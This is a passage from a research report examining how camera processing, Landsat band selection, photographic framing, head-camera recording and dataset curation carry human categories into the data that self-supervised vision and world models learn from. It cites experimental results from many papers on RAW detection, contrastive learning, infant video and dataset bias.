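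Designers want 80 numbers per window instead of several hundred to reduce computation, but the bands are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top because of the listeners' judgments. As with the colour mosaic, no word or type of sound determines where the bands lie. Still, the bands may be more closely connected to human categories than anything comparable in pictures, because people speak to be heard, and the sounds that distinguish words are ones that human ears can tell apart.

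### Training on unprocessed sensor output

If finished images are processed to suit human eyes, an obvious experiment is to train on the sensor readings instead. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that each stage of a conventional image processor is meant to suit human perception and does not address what a later vision program needs. Most of the experiments use object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The usual score, average precision, rises when a detector finds more of the labelled objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately.

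For *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 7,785 photographs in daylight, low light, rain and fog, kept a RAW and a finished version of each, and labelled objects in 62 everyday categories. A detector whose underlying network was first trained on finished images scored 34.0 out of 100 on the finished photographs and 33.7 on the RAW ones. When that first stage of training used RAW-style images instead, the score on the RAW photographs rose to 34.8. The advantage over finished photographs was larger in rain, at 36.1 against 32.9.

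The comparison does not fully separate RAW data from finished pictures. Li and colleagues had already interpolated the colours in their RAW photographs and applied a brightness curve. They had no large RAW collection for the first stage of training, so they made RAW-like images by reversing the processing on more than a million finished pictures, and used a network trained on finished pictures as a teacher. Without the teacher, the score was 34.1.

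Two experiments from 2026 used data closer to the sensor's original output. Liu and colleagues further trained a pretrained detector on readings still proportional to the light received. On a lenient measure of box placement, the detector scored lower with these readings than with ordinary camera output in all six tests, including 0.230 against 0.324 on the photographs by Li and colleagues. On a stricter measure, it scored higher with the unprocessed readings in one test, a set of very dark scenes, by 0.371 to 0.355.

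In *RAWDet-7*, Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) combined four existing collections into about 25,000 training and 7,600 test images from five sensors. They ran a large detector, already trained on finished images, on several versions of the test images without changing the detector. It scored 0.188 on finished images and 0.075 on proportional 12-bit sensor readings. When they put the readings through a logarithm and a curve with one trainable exponent, the score rose to 0.201. The small lead over finished images means little, because the exponent was fitted to the task and the finished images received no similar adjustment. But because a brightness curve closed the gap, the detector's trouble with the sensor readings came largely from their unfamiliar brightness scale.

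*Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) reports that Lu and Murmann replaced the whole processor with a fixed calculation called Log-Gradient and got surprisingly good results in classifying images. Researchers have had mixed results when training on RAW from scratch. RAW-Adapter reports that performance can fall severely without a network pretrained on finished images. *ReRAW* (2025) found training from scratch effective, provided that the synthetic RAW images were of high quality. But those images were reconstructed from finished pictures, so the training data had still passed through processing designed for human viewers.

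These detectors all learned from human labels, so none of them is a predictor of the SmartVault kind. Fatima and colleagues had another model label the finished versions of the photographs and then checked the results by hand, so an object that showed up only in the RAW version could not count. The experiments indicate that cars and bicycles remain recognisable without most of the processing, so the processing did not put those categories into the pictures. They give no reason to think that a predictor trained on RAW would develop stranger concepts. Its data would also be less uniform, because processing normally smooths over the differences between sensors from different makers. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they shifted the colour of the light, the exposure or the number of brightness levels away from the training conditions. A predictor trained on RAW would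 have to use more of its capacity to model how particular cameras are engineered.

### Satellite bands for crops and ores

The Landsat satellites have recorded the Earth's surface since 1972, using sensors that each measure light in several ranges of wavelength, called bands. NASA's *Spectral Bands and Applications* says that the first digital scanner had four bands and essentially mimicked the colour-infrared film of the Second World War. For its successor, the Thematic Mapper, the programme's managers asked scientists from many fields which bands would best help them answer their questions.

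*Selection of a Seventh Spectral Band for the Landsat-D Thematic Mapper* (Holmes and Nuesch, 1978) describes how the sensor's bands were chosen. In 1975, four panels of specialists drew up specifications on the understanding that the sensor would be used mainly for agriculture. Three of the panels asked for two bands in the near infrared, where vegetation reflects strongly. In later simulations, the readings in two neighbouring near-infrared bands had a correlation of about 0.99, so the planners merged them and added a blue band. The red band, from 0.63 to 0.69 micrometres, includes the wavelengths that chlorophyll absorbs most.

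The sensor had room for a seventh band. Holmes and Nuesch telephoned more than thirty researchers, whose opinions of individual proposals ranged from strong support to total rejection. Some geologists wanted a band near 2.2 micrometres because it reveals rock that hot water has chemically altered, and such rock can lead prospectors to metals. Others thought this purpose too narrow and preferred a second band for heat radiation.

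To test the 2.2-micrometre proposal, Holmes and Nuesch used measured spectra of rock samples to calculate what the satellite would record, allowing for sunlight, the atmosphere and sensor noise. They then worked out how often a simple statistical classifier would tell altered rock from unaltered rock. Its predicted accuracy was 78% with the planned bands and 92% with an extra band from 2.08 to 2.35 micrometres. They recommended that band, and the Thematic Mapper flew with it on Landsats 4 and 5.

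Physics limited their options, since the atmosphere is practically opaque between 2.5 and 2.8 micrometres. They ranked a band near 1.2 micrometres third partly because detectors were not very sensitive there. They also regretted that they couldn't test every proposal the same way, because some parts of the spectrum had too few measurements. Earlier decisions about which rocks and wavelengths to measure therefore also influenced the outcome.

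Here the choice does vary with a category. If altered rock had stood out at another wavelength, the study would have favoured another band. The choice also leaves a trace, because every later image contains readings from that band. Whether it makes the category more useful for prediction takes a short calculation. Let C be whether the rock is altered, X the satellite's readings, and H the uncertainty about a quantity. Then the information that C and X share is

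I(C; X) = H(C) − H(C | X) = H(X) − H(X | C)

The middle expression is how much the readings reduce uncertainty about the rock, and the last is how much knowing the rock reduces uncertainty about the readings. The two are equal, so a band that helps a geologist identify altered rock also makes the label "altered rock" more useful for predicting the readings. Classification accuracy is only a rough guide to this quantity, and almost any extra band would increase the quantity slightly. The test requires a comparison with a randomly placed band, which Holmes and Nuesch had no reason to make. But the signature of altered rock occupies a small part of the spectrum, so most randomly placed bands would have missed it.

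The case for "vegetation" is weaker, even though agriculture was the main purpose. Leaves are bright across a wide range of the near infrared, so many randomly chosen bands would have registered them. The correlation of 0.99 also suggests that a band's exact position within that range hardly mattered.

A predictor's task determines what it would learn from the seventh band. Rocks barely change between satellite passes, so a model that forecasts the next image could do well by copying the last one. A model that fills in one band from the others would benefit more from learning to recognise a class of rocks that stand out near 2.2 micrometres. Geologists use the same relations between bands when they divide one by another to highlight a mineral. For example, USGS notes that iron oxides appear light in an image made by dividing the red band by the blue.

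The predictor would not learn from this that altered rock can lead to metal, or that anyone wants metal. Hot water changes rock whether or not people are interested, so the category marks a physical difference. The human contribution was to choose an instrument that registers it. That choice now influences sensors that have nothing to do with crops. According to NASA, almost all modern sensors of this type have bands similar to the Thematic Mapper's, including some in orbit around other planets.

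## Where cameras are placed and how pictures are framed

Framing is the choice of where to place a camera, where to point it, how much of the scene to include and when to record. Landsat records whatever passes beneath it, but a person taking an ordinary photograph makes these choices. Someone photographing a dog, for example, walks up to it, crouches, waits until it turns its head and puts it in the middle of the frame.

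Photographer bias is people's tendency to put what interests them near the centre of a picture. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, give it as one of two main reasons why viewers mostly look at the middle of a picture. The other is that viewers tend to start there. Centre bias is a wider term that applies to both datasets and models. A dataset has a centre bias if objects lie in the middle of its pictures more often than elsewhere, and a model has one if it recognises things better there.

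Framing a picture around a dog passes the first two parts of this report's test, as aiming a camera at the SmartVault's diamond did. Whether the framing also makes "dog" more useful for prediction depends on what the model has to predict.

### Objects in the middle of the picture

ImageNet, long a standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers, contains about 1.3 million web photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) used boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects to measure how close each box's centre was to the centre of the picture and how much of the picture the box covered. In most categories, objects tended to be near the centre, and the average box covered about half the picture. Objects rarely appeared in the corners.

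Some of the centring follows from how large the object is in the picture. If a square object covers half of a square picture, each of its sides is √0.5, or about 0.71, of the picture's side. For the whole object to fit in the frame, its centre must lie within a central square 0.29 as wide as the picture, which is about 9% of the picture's area. A photographer who steps that close therefore more or less centres the object, even without meaning to. A randomly aimed camera would seldom be so close to one object, and it would cut many objects off at the edge of the frame.

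Centring also occurs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, mapped the positions of these objects and found them concentrated towards the middle. They suggested that people are used to centring whatever matters to them because the human eye resolves fine detail only in a small central region, and that people also find centred pictures more pleasing. Both causes apply equally to any kind of object, so centring indicates more directly that somebody wanted to show an object than what category it belongs to.

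In 2019, Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a test set meant to remove some of these habits. They paid workers to photograph household objects at home and told them how to rotate each object, which background to use and what viewpoint to shoot from. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet lost roughly 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, though larger models trained on captioned web pictures have since recovered much of that loss. But the instructions did not remove the centring. Taesiri and others later zoomed in on different parts of the ObjectNet pictures and found that models were most accurate on the middle, as Fatima and colleagues recount.

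Moving the object is a more direct test. Szabó and Horváth shifted each of 100 ImageNet pictures until its object touched the edge, wrapping whatever left one side round to the other. VGG-16, an older classifier, scored 70.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 7% on the shifted ones. When they retrained it on pictures randomly shifted by up to a quarter of the width and height, it scored 62% on the shifted pictures and lost about four points on ordinary ones. So the network could learn to recognise objects at the edge, but little in its original training pictures required it to.

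Position was not the whole trouble, as Fatima and colleagues found when they varied an object's size and surroundings too. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with plausible background, and pasted the objects back at various sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. Some objects went back onto their own background and others onto one from an unrelated picture. A ResNet-50, another common classifier, scored 76.1% on the untouched pictures and as follows on the altered ones:

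| Object's share of the picture | Background | Centre (%) | Corner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Its own | 65.9 | 64.2 |
| One quarter | Unrelated | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| One sixteenth | Its own | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| One sixteenth | Unrelated | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Size and background mattered much more than position. Part of the drop for small objects would probably occur however a model had been trained, because an object 56 pixels wide has less detail than a larger one. The drop on unrelated backgrounds is more informative because it shows that, when the object was small, the network relied heavily on its usual surroundings, such as the water around a sea lion. A photographer's framing thus includes a typical setting as well as an object, and a model can learn either.

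Newer models still do better when objects are near the middle of the picture. Chew and colleagues tested 17 models of the CLIP family, most of which learn by matching pictures with their captions. They used photographs in which a smaller object stood on, under or beside a piece of furniture, and the models had to choose, from four descriptions, the one that named both things. OpenAI's smaller CLIP model chose correctly in 62.9% of cases when the smaller object was on the furniture, near the middle of the picture, and in 31.9% when it was off centre. A larger version scored 94.2% and 76.7%. The gap ranged from 17.5 to 56 percentage points across the 17 models, and it persisted in artificial pictures where every object was the same size.

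In one common design, Chew and colleagues traced the loss to a late stage of processing, when the network combines the outputs of all its parts into one summary. Before that stage, the parts that handled the edge of the picture still encoded the object there. Captions may mostly name what is in the middle of a picture, which could explain why the summary favours the middle. Establishing this as the cause would require comparing models trained on differently framed pictures.

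### What two crops of a picture have in common

Captions and category labels come from people, so these failures don't settle whether framing can teach a model about objects when there are no labels. One widely used kind of self-supervised learning suggests how it could. The method, called contrastive learning, cuts two random crops from the same picture and alters their colours. It then trains a network to give the two crops similar representations and to give crops from other pictures different ones. If s(a, b) is the similarity between the representations of crops a and b, the loss for a pair from one picture is

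loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / (exp(s(a, b)/τ) + Σ exp(s(a, c)/τ)) ]

where the sum runs over crops c from other pictures, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar crops from dissimilar ones. The loss is low when a resembles b more than it resembles any c.

Suppose a dog fills the picture. One crop might show an ear and the other a paw, and the network has to find something that they share and that crops from other pictures lack. A good candidate is that both show part of a dog. They do so because the photographer filled the frame with one animal, even though nobody labelled the picture.

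Now take a scene of ten equally large objects, and suppose that each crop lands on exactly one of them. Whichever object the first crop lands on, the second lands on the same one with a probability of 1/10. In the other nine cases out of ten, training pushes the network to represent two different things, perhaps a chair and a lamp, as alike. If the objects differ in size and object i takes up a share pᵢ of the picture, the probability that the crops match is

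P(same object) = Σ pᵢ²

If one object takes up half the picture and nine others divide the rest equally, the share of matching pairs is 0.25 + 9 × (1/18)², or about 0.28, compared with 0.1 if all ten were the same size. A photographer can therefore nearly triple the share by moving closer to one object, even if the other nine stay in the frame.

The predictor in the SmartVault forecasts frames instead of matching crops, but framing could still help it learn about objects by giving them more weight in the loss. If every pixel counts equally, an object that covers half the frame contributes 50 times as many pixels to the loss as one that covers 1%. Training would then push a predictor of limited size more strongly to learn how the object covering half the frame moves.

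### The dispute over object-centred photographs

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argued that much of the success of contrastive methods comes from training on pictures with a single central object. They trained one such method, MoCo v2, on three sets of about the same size: 118,000 COCO scenes, 118,000 single objects cropped from COCO, and a tenth of ImageNet. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations. They tested the classifiers on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs, once with whole pictures and once with single objects cropped from them, and measured average precision out of 100.

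| Training pictures | Whole Pascal pictures | Single objects from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Single objects from COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The network trained on whole scenes did best on whole pictures and worst on single objects. To explain this, Purushwalkam and Gupta argued that a network can recognise a whole picture from objects that usually occur together, even if it confuses those objects with each other. If test pictures with a sofa often have a television too, a network that can't tell the two apart may still score well.

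The network trained on single objects was again ahead, by 74.9 to 73.6, on whole Pascal pictures that contained either a table or a chair but not both. This test checked whether each network had simply done best on pictures like those it had trained on. The lead is small, but it is in the same direction as the earlier result.

Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*. They trained networks on 118,000 pictures each from ImageNet (an average of 1.7 objects per picture), COCO (7.3) and OpenImages (8.4). When they kept the trained networks frozen, their results partly agreed with the earlier ones. Training on ImageNet was better for recognising breeds of pets (68.9 to COCO's 62.6), while training on COCO was better for recognising places (47.3 to 45.0). But when they trained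 the whole network further for each new task, the advantage of single-object pictures disappeared. The COCO network matched the ImageNet one at detecting objects in Pascal pictures (53.0 each) and was slightly better at outlining them.

The training set did not have to be balanced either. A version of ImageNet in which a few categories supplied most of the pictures worked about as well as one with equal numbers from each. A network trained on driving footage, where nearly every frame has a road and parked cars, matched the ImageNet network at labelling the parts of street scenes.

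Part of their explanation concerns the crops. The ten-object example assumes that each crop shows one object, but crops usually cover between 20% and 100% of the picture. In a square picture, the smallest square crops have sides 0.447 times the picture's width, so their position can vary over 0.553 of the width in each direction. Two such crops miss each other horizontally with a probability of ((0.553 − 0.447)/0.553)², or about 4%, and they miss horizontally or vertically about 7% of the time. Larger crops miss less often, and two square crops that each cover more than a quarter of the picture always overlap. Van Gansbeke and colleagues measured the overlap between real crops and also found that they rarely missed each other completely. Forcing the crops to overlap less hardly changed later performance. They reasoned that two patches of one photograph still share a viewpoint, colours and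 lighting.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Training the whole network on a new task with labels can repair a representation that had confused chairs with tables. Van Gansbeke and colleagues cited evidence that mostly simple features, such as edges and textures, survive that further training. Their result is useful to an engineer who needs a starting point, but it is weaker evidence of which concepts the network had before anyone supplied labels. The frozen tests give more direct evidence of that, and in those tests single-object pictures helped with single objects.

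Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, found evidence that mixing objects can be a problem. When they trained MoCo v2 on COCO and tested it on flowers, its accuracy often declined as training went on. They attributed this to the network confusing things that appear together, such as giraffes and zebras. Accuracy improved more steadily when they confined each pair of crops to the area around one object. But using hand-drawn boxes to set these areas often made MoCo v2 worse, perhaps because the small objects in some boxes were too hard to tell apart. Boxes that Mo and colleagues derived from the network's own responses often worked better.

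Those responses are also relevant to where the concept of an object comes from. To find the boxes, Mo and colleagues looked for the regions that most distinguished a picture from others. These regions matched the true outlines of objects only roughly, with an average overlap of 0.32 on COCO, where 1 is a perfect match, but a network trained without labels on crowded scenes had still learned something about where objects are.

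Motion is another way to group the parts of an object. A chair's legs and seat stay together as the camera moves past, whether or not anyone centred the chair. Purushwalkam and Gupta cut video frames into regions, tracked each region over time, and trained a network to represent its earlier and later appearances as similar. On single objects from Pascal, this network scored 75.9, compared with 70.9 for one trained in the usual way on frames from the same videos. But people had chosen those videos for research on tracking objects, and people had aimed the cameras for every picture in COCO and OpenImages. None of these experiments compared framed pictures with unframed ones.

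### Cameras on children's heads

Nobody aims a head-worn camera shot by shot. For the SAYCam dataset, three young children wore head cameras for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 31 months. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used 472 hours of this video, about 40 days of a child's waking life. They trained networks on it without labels, froze them, and tested them on nine tasks that involved recognising or outlining things. They expressed each score as a percentage of what the same kind of network achieved after training on all of ImageNet.

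Networks trained on a single child's video averaged between 64.5% and 69.7%, and one trained on video from all three children reached 70.2%. An untrained network scored 18.6%, and one trained on a tenth of ImageNet scored 69.7%. Orhan and Lake also took the network trained on one child's video and showed it pictures from ImageNet's categories. It tended to place dogs near other dogs, and likewise for birds, vehicles, clothing and food. So a model can learn a fair amount about how people categorize things, even without labels or a photographer to frame each shot.

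The head-camera networks responded less to the main object and more to the background than the ImageNet network did, which fits the crop argument. In the commentary *Beyond learnability*, Yuan raises the possibility that such differences reveal something about how children learn categories. But framing may not be the only cause. Orhan and Lake found that networks trained on small parts of ImageNet were also less focused on objects, although those pictures are just as well centred. They suggested that a network learns to ignore the background only after training on objects against many different backgrounds.

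More footage of the same kind has helped little so far. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) collected 868 hours of sharper video from 31 families, the largest dataset of its type according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). They trained DINOv2, a newer self-supervised method, from scratch on several collections, then froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to sort ImageNet pictures into their 1,000 categories.

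| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 77.6 |
| Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 54.4 |
| SAYCam | 52.5 |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours | 53.3 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3 |
| No training | 1.4 |

Doubling the BabyView footage made no difference to this score. By extending the trend, Long and colleagues estimated that a network would need more than 10 million hours (over 1,100 years) of such video to match the one trained on ImageNet. The adults' footage gave nearly the same result as the children's, so the child's point of view is not the main obstacle.

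The gap of about 24 points is too large for framing alone to explain. The test uses ImageNet pictures, which favours a network trained on ImageNet. Head-camera video also has motion blur and repeatedly shows the same few rooms. Yang (2025) ran an object detector over the BabyView recordings and found that a small set of objects dominated what the infants saw. Variety seems to matter a good deal. In Orhan and Lake's experiments, 200 hours of short YouTube clips filmed in many places gave a relative score of 74.5%, while 200 hours of adults' head-camera video gave 65.6%.

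The training method also matters. Orhan and Lake got their best results from DINO, which learns by matching different crops of a picture, and their worst from a method that fills in hidden patches, which makes it closer to a predictor. Those networks learned from separate frames. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained video models on one child's recordings. They found that the models represented objects more accurately and robustly than image models trained on the same recordings. As with the tracked regions, changes over time supplied some of the information missing from single frames.

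### Who frames a head camera's view

The person wearing a head camera still influences how its pictures are framed. Infants, for example, tend to turn their heads towards whatever they look at. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the head camera's picture. In BabyView's field of view, which is 100 degrees high and 75 wide, a circle with that radius would take up roughly a sixth of the frame. Whatever interests the child is therefore usually near the middle, much as in a photograph, although the child isn't trying to compose a picture.

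*Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with head-camera video and eye-tracking data from 38 toddlers playing with their caregivers. The researchers cut one set of images from the places where the toddlers were looking and another from random places in the same frames, then trained networks on each set. As the title indicates, the toddlers' gaze helped the networks learn about objects. The random crops only partly resemble a blind recording, because the toddlers had already turned the camera towards the toys.

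Children also attend to different things as they age. *EgoBabyVLM* describes an earlier study of 143 hours of head-camera video in which faces became less common and hands more common as the infants grew older. "Face" and "hand" do well on the three-part test in such footage, because the child turns towards faces and hands, bringing more of them into the frame, and because they cause much of what happens next in the picture.

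SAYCam's narrow vertical view often missed the children's hands and whatever they were handling. Long and colleagues therefore turned BabyView's camera upright to fit both an adult's face and the objects in the child's hands into one picture. Some researchers have also cropped the frames before training. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an earlier study of SAYCam, shrank each frame and kept a square from near the middle, moved up slightly to leave out the time stamp. For a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, that square covers about 57% of the picture.

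Parents decide much of what the camera records, because they put it on the child, switch it on, and choose the toys and rooms in front of it. BabyView's families recorded when they wished and left out private moments such as bathtime. They could also withdraw any part of a recording for six months afterwards, which is a form of filtering after capture. In 24 of the 31 families, at least one parent had a graduate degree, and seven were families of child development researchers.

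SAYCam's organisers left the timing of recordings partly to chance. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), they strongly encouraged each family to record one hour a week at a fixed time and another at a random time. The random hour makes it harder for parents to save the camera for playtime or a trip to the zoo, but the child wearing the camera still affects what it films by turning towards a parent's face. A camera left at a random spot would avoid the child's influence, while one strapped to an animal would follow the animal's interests.

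## How image and video collections are selected and edited

Curation means selecting, filtering, balancing and cutting recordings after capture. It includes withdrawing part of a recording, as BabyView's families could. Companies that build large training sets have billions of pictures and clips, too many for people to look at, so software makes most of the selections. Human concepts can still guide the result, depending on how people built that software and what they trained it on.

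### From 17 billion Instagram pictures to 1.7 billion

DINOv3 is a self-supervised image model from Meta and a successor to the DINO and DINOv2 methods that other researchers tried on head-camera footage. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe this kind of training as learning "directly from raw pixel data" and as "requiring no human intervention". The pictures reached the model as follows:

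1. People took pictures and posted them publicly on Instagram. They had already framed each one and thought it worth showing.
2. Instagram moderated the posts to help remove harmful content, a category that people define. About 17 billion pictures remained.
3. DINOv2 turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped pictures with similar lists. It made 200 million small clusters, then grouped these into 8 million, 800,000, 100,000 and finally 25,000. The team sampled from the clusters in a balanced way and kept 1,689 million pictures. No label entered this step.
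4. The team chose some existing datasets as seeds and searched the pool for similar pictures, so as to cover concepts relevant to later tasks. Human categories enter through the choice of seeds.
5. The team added public research datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of street views. ImageNet's makers had gathered its pictures by searching for named categories.

The clustering step does the most to reduce the influence of what people like to post. If a pool has 900 selfies and 100 pictures of lighthouses, and each kind forms one cluster, taking 100 pictures from each cluster raises the share of lighthouses from 10% to 50%. But the clusters depend on which pictures DINOv2 represents as similar, and DINOv2 was trained on a collection whose makers curated it using a similar search from seed datasets. Clustering can therefore pass on earlier choices that involved human categories, even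 though it uses no labels.

ImageNet also had far more weight in training than its size suggests. One training step in ten used only pictures from its 1,000-category version. Training ran for a million steps of 4,096 pictures each, so the 1.3 million pictures in that version were used about 410 million times in total, or more than 300 times each. The other pictures were used, on average, about twice at most. Training did not use ImageNet's labels, but people had collected its pictures to illustrate those labels.

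Siméoni and colleagues measured the effect of curation by training a model on each version of the data for a fifth of the usual time. The scores below are percentages from tests of how well each model recognised ImageNet's categories, household objects in ObjectNet, and plant and animal species, and how well it found other pictures of the same Paris landmark.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Species | Landmarks |
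|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Search from seeds only | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Curation helped a great deal with species and landmarks but added less than three points for everyday objects, so the model didn't need step 3, 4 or 5 to learn to tell everyday objects apart. This is weak evidence that it could have learned to do so without people, because Siméoni and colleagues' "raw" pool still consisted of moderated Instagram posts.

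### How developers cut and filter video

Many recent video collections are used to train world models, which predict how a scene will change, often in response to actions. World models are the working systems most similar to the SmartVault's predictor. In *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA lists the usual steps: split long videos into shots, filter the clips, describe each clip in words, remove near-duplicates, and sort the remaining clips by resolution and aspect ratio.

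*Sekai2* (2026) describes a smaller collection and gives counts for several of these steps. Its developers ran the text and camera checks separately on the 3,164 hours that remained after they removed duplicates.

| Check | Clips that passed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate clips | 173,303 | |
| Motion and picture quality | 142,844 | 18% |
| Duplicates | 134,880 | 6% |
| Text recognition | 88,835 | 34% |
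| Quality of the estimated camera path | 109,846 of 134,169 | 18% |
| Text, camera path and a valid caption | 74,603 | |

The developers thus discarded 57% of the candidates, although they added back 5,608 clips with little motion that they had curated separately. The text check alone rejected a third of the clips tested. A program can measure motion, sharpness and duplication without any concept of what a clip shows, but text is a human category, and programs that recognise it have normally learned from labelled examples. The caption requirement brings in language more directly, because clips without a valid caption are missing even if someone later trains on the frames alone.

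Larger pipelines discard more. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA started with 3 billion videos and used 347.7 million clips. Even if every clip came from a different video, at least 88% of the videos went unused. NVIDIA also used a model to score still images for beauty and photorealism. *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026) assessed clips for composition and "semantic usefulness", then curated them further according to human preferences. Beauty scores normally come from models trained on people's ratings, and they probably don't measure any physical quantity.

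Another model often writes the captions. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA describes cutting each clip into five-second windows and having a vision-language model write a factual caption for each window. A world model trained with these captions receives human words regardless of what the video shows.

Some steps, however, remove traces of human choices from the footage. A model trained to predict television that hasn't been split into shots would do better if it learned when editors cut, for instance to the face of whoever starts speaking. Splitting the footage at the cuts removes most of that pattern. The software that finds the cuts can itself depend on human judgment, as in *Hy-Nomas* (2026), which fine-tuned its software on annotated examples. The filters in *AlayaWorld* (2026) also remove subtitles, watermarks and the score displays that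 video games lay over the picture. But the same pipeline rejects clips in which nothing moves, so it would discard footage of an object sitting untouched and keep footage of someone taking it.

### How many bits a selection rule adds

Siméoni and colleagues' clustering kept about one picture in ten, and so did NVIDIA, which used 767 million of the 7.8 billion images it had collected for *Cosmos 3*. The effect of such a cut is easiest to calculate for a simple yes/no rule. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing picture x from the pool. If the rule keeps a tenth of the pool, each surviving picture becomes ten times as likely, so its new probability is p′(x) = 10 p(x). The KL divergence, which measured the distance between two distributions in the SmartVault's loss, is then

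KL[p′, p] = Σ p′(x) log₂(p′(x) / p(x)) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per picture

Keeping one picture in ten can shift the distribution of pictures by at most 3.3 bits per picture kept. A photograph compressed to 100 kilobytes takes up 800,000 bits, about 240,000 times as much. If a curator picked the tenth at random, the selection would shift the distribution by zero bits.

A selection rule can supply a large share of the information about what a picture shows, even if it supplies very little of the information in the whole picture. Suppose a rule keeps 100 of 1,000 equally common categories and drops the rest. A predictor that learned the rule would improve its forecast of a whole picture by only 3.3 bits out of 800,000, so pixel prediction gives training little reason to favour the rule for its own sake. But most of those 800,000 bits describe details like the exact shade of each blade of grass.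 Identifying one of the 1,000 categories takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the rule supplies a third of them.

The rule also affects what the remaining bits describe. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of the pool, and the rule keeps a tenth of the pool, including every picture of a dog. Dogs then appear in 10% of the training set, so for the same amount of training, a predictor is trained on ten times as many examples of fur, ears and legs. The rule favours dogs consistently, while details such as the grass vary from picture to picture. Models such as V-JEPA, which predict representations instead of pixels, can leave out much of the fine detail, so differences in subject matter may make up a larger part of what they learn.

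### Telling collections apart

Selection can leave traces that a classifier detects. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections, and it identified the source of new pictures 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Differences in subject matter explained only part of this. On pictures of cars cropped from five collections, the classifier scored 61%, where chance was 20%. Side views were more common in one collection, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars. Torralba and Efros also remarked that it makes little sense to call a picture of the visual world unbiased without naming an observer and a task, since a bird perceives a different world from a human.

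Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three far larger collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, captioned pictures from the web; and DataComp, which its makers filtered from a huge web crawl. A neural network trained on a million pictures from each collection identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who had unlimited time to browse the training pictures, averaged 45.4%. When Liu and He instead split one collection at random into three, the network did no better than chance on new pictures, so it hadn't just been finding patterns in noise.

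They also trained a simple classifier on the representations of a frozen self-supervised model that had learned by filling in hidden patches of pictures. The classifier scored 78.4% when the model had learned from the three collections without being told which collection each picture came from, and 76.2% when the same kind of model had learned only from ImageNet. Self-supervised representations therefore preserve the traces of selection, but mostly through features that a model can learn from other pictures.

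In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what identifies the collection a picture came from. They removed most of the information from the pictures in different ways and trained a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1 |
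| Map of object categories | 69.8 |
| Long written caption | 66.1 |
| Short written caption | 63.8 |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour only | 48.5 |
| Chance | 33.3 |

YFCC had more outdoor scenes and people, and DataComp had more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. DataComp also had the fewest different objects per picture. Its makers had kept pictures similar to those in ImageNet, and Zeng and colleagues suggested that this filter may have carried over ImageNet's bias toward pictures of single objects.

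These scores overstate how much the collections differ in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found it odd that a network with only 7,000 parameters had scored 72.4% in Liu and He's experiments, well above the human researchers. They noticed that the original sizes of the pictures differ between collections, and that resizing a picture to a standard size leaves faint marks. When they gave trained classifiers meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Classifiers trained on the resizing marks alone scored 88% to 89%, better than those trained on the pictures.

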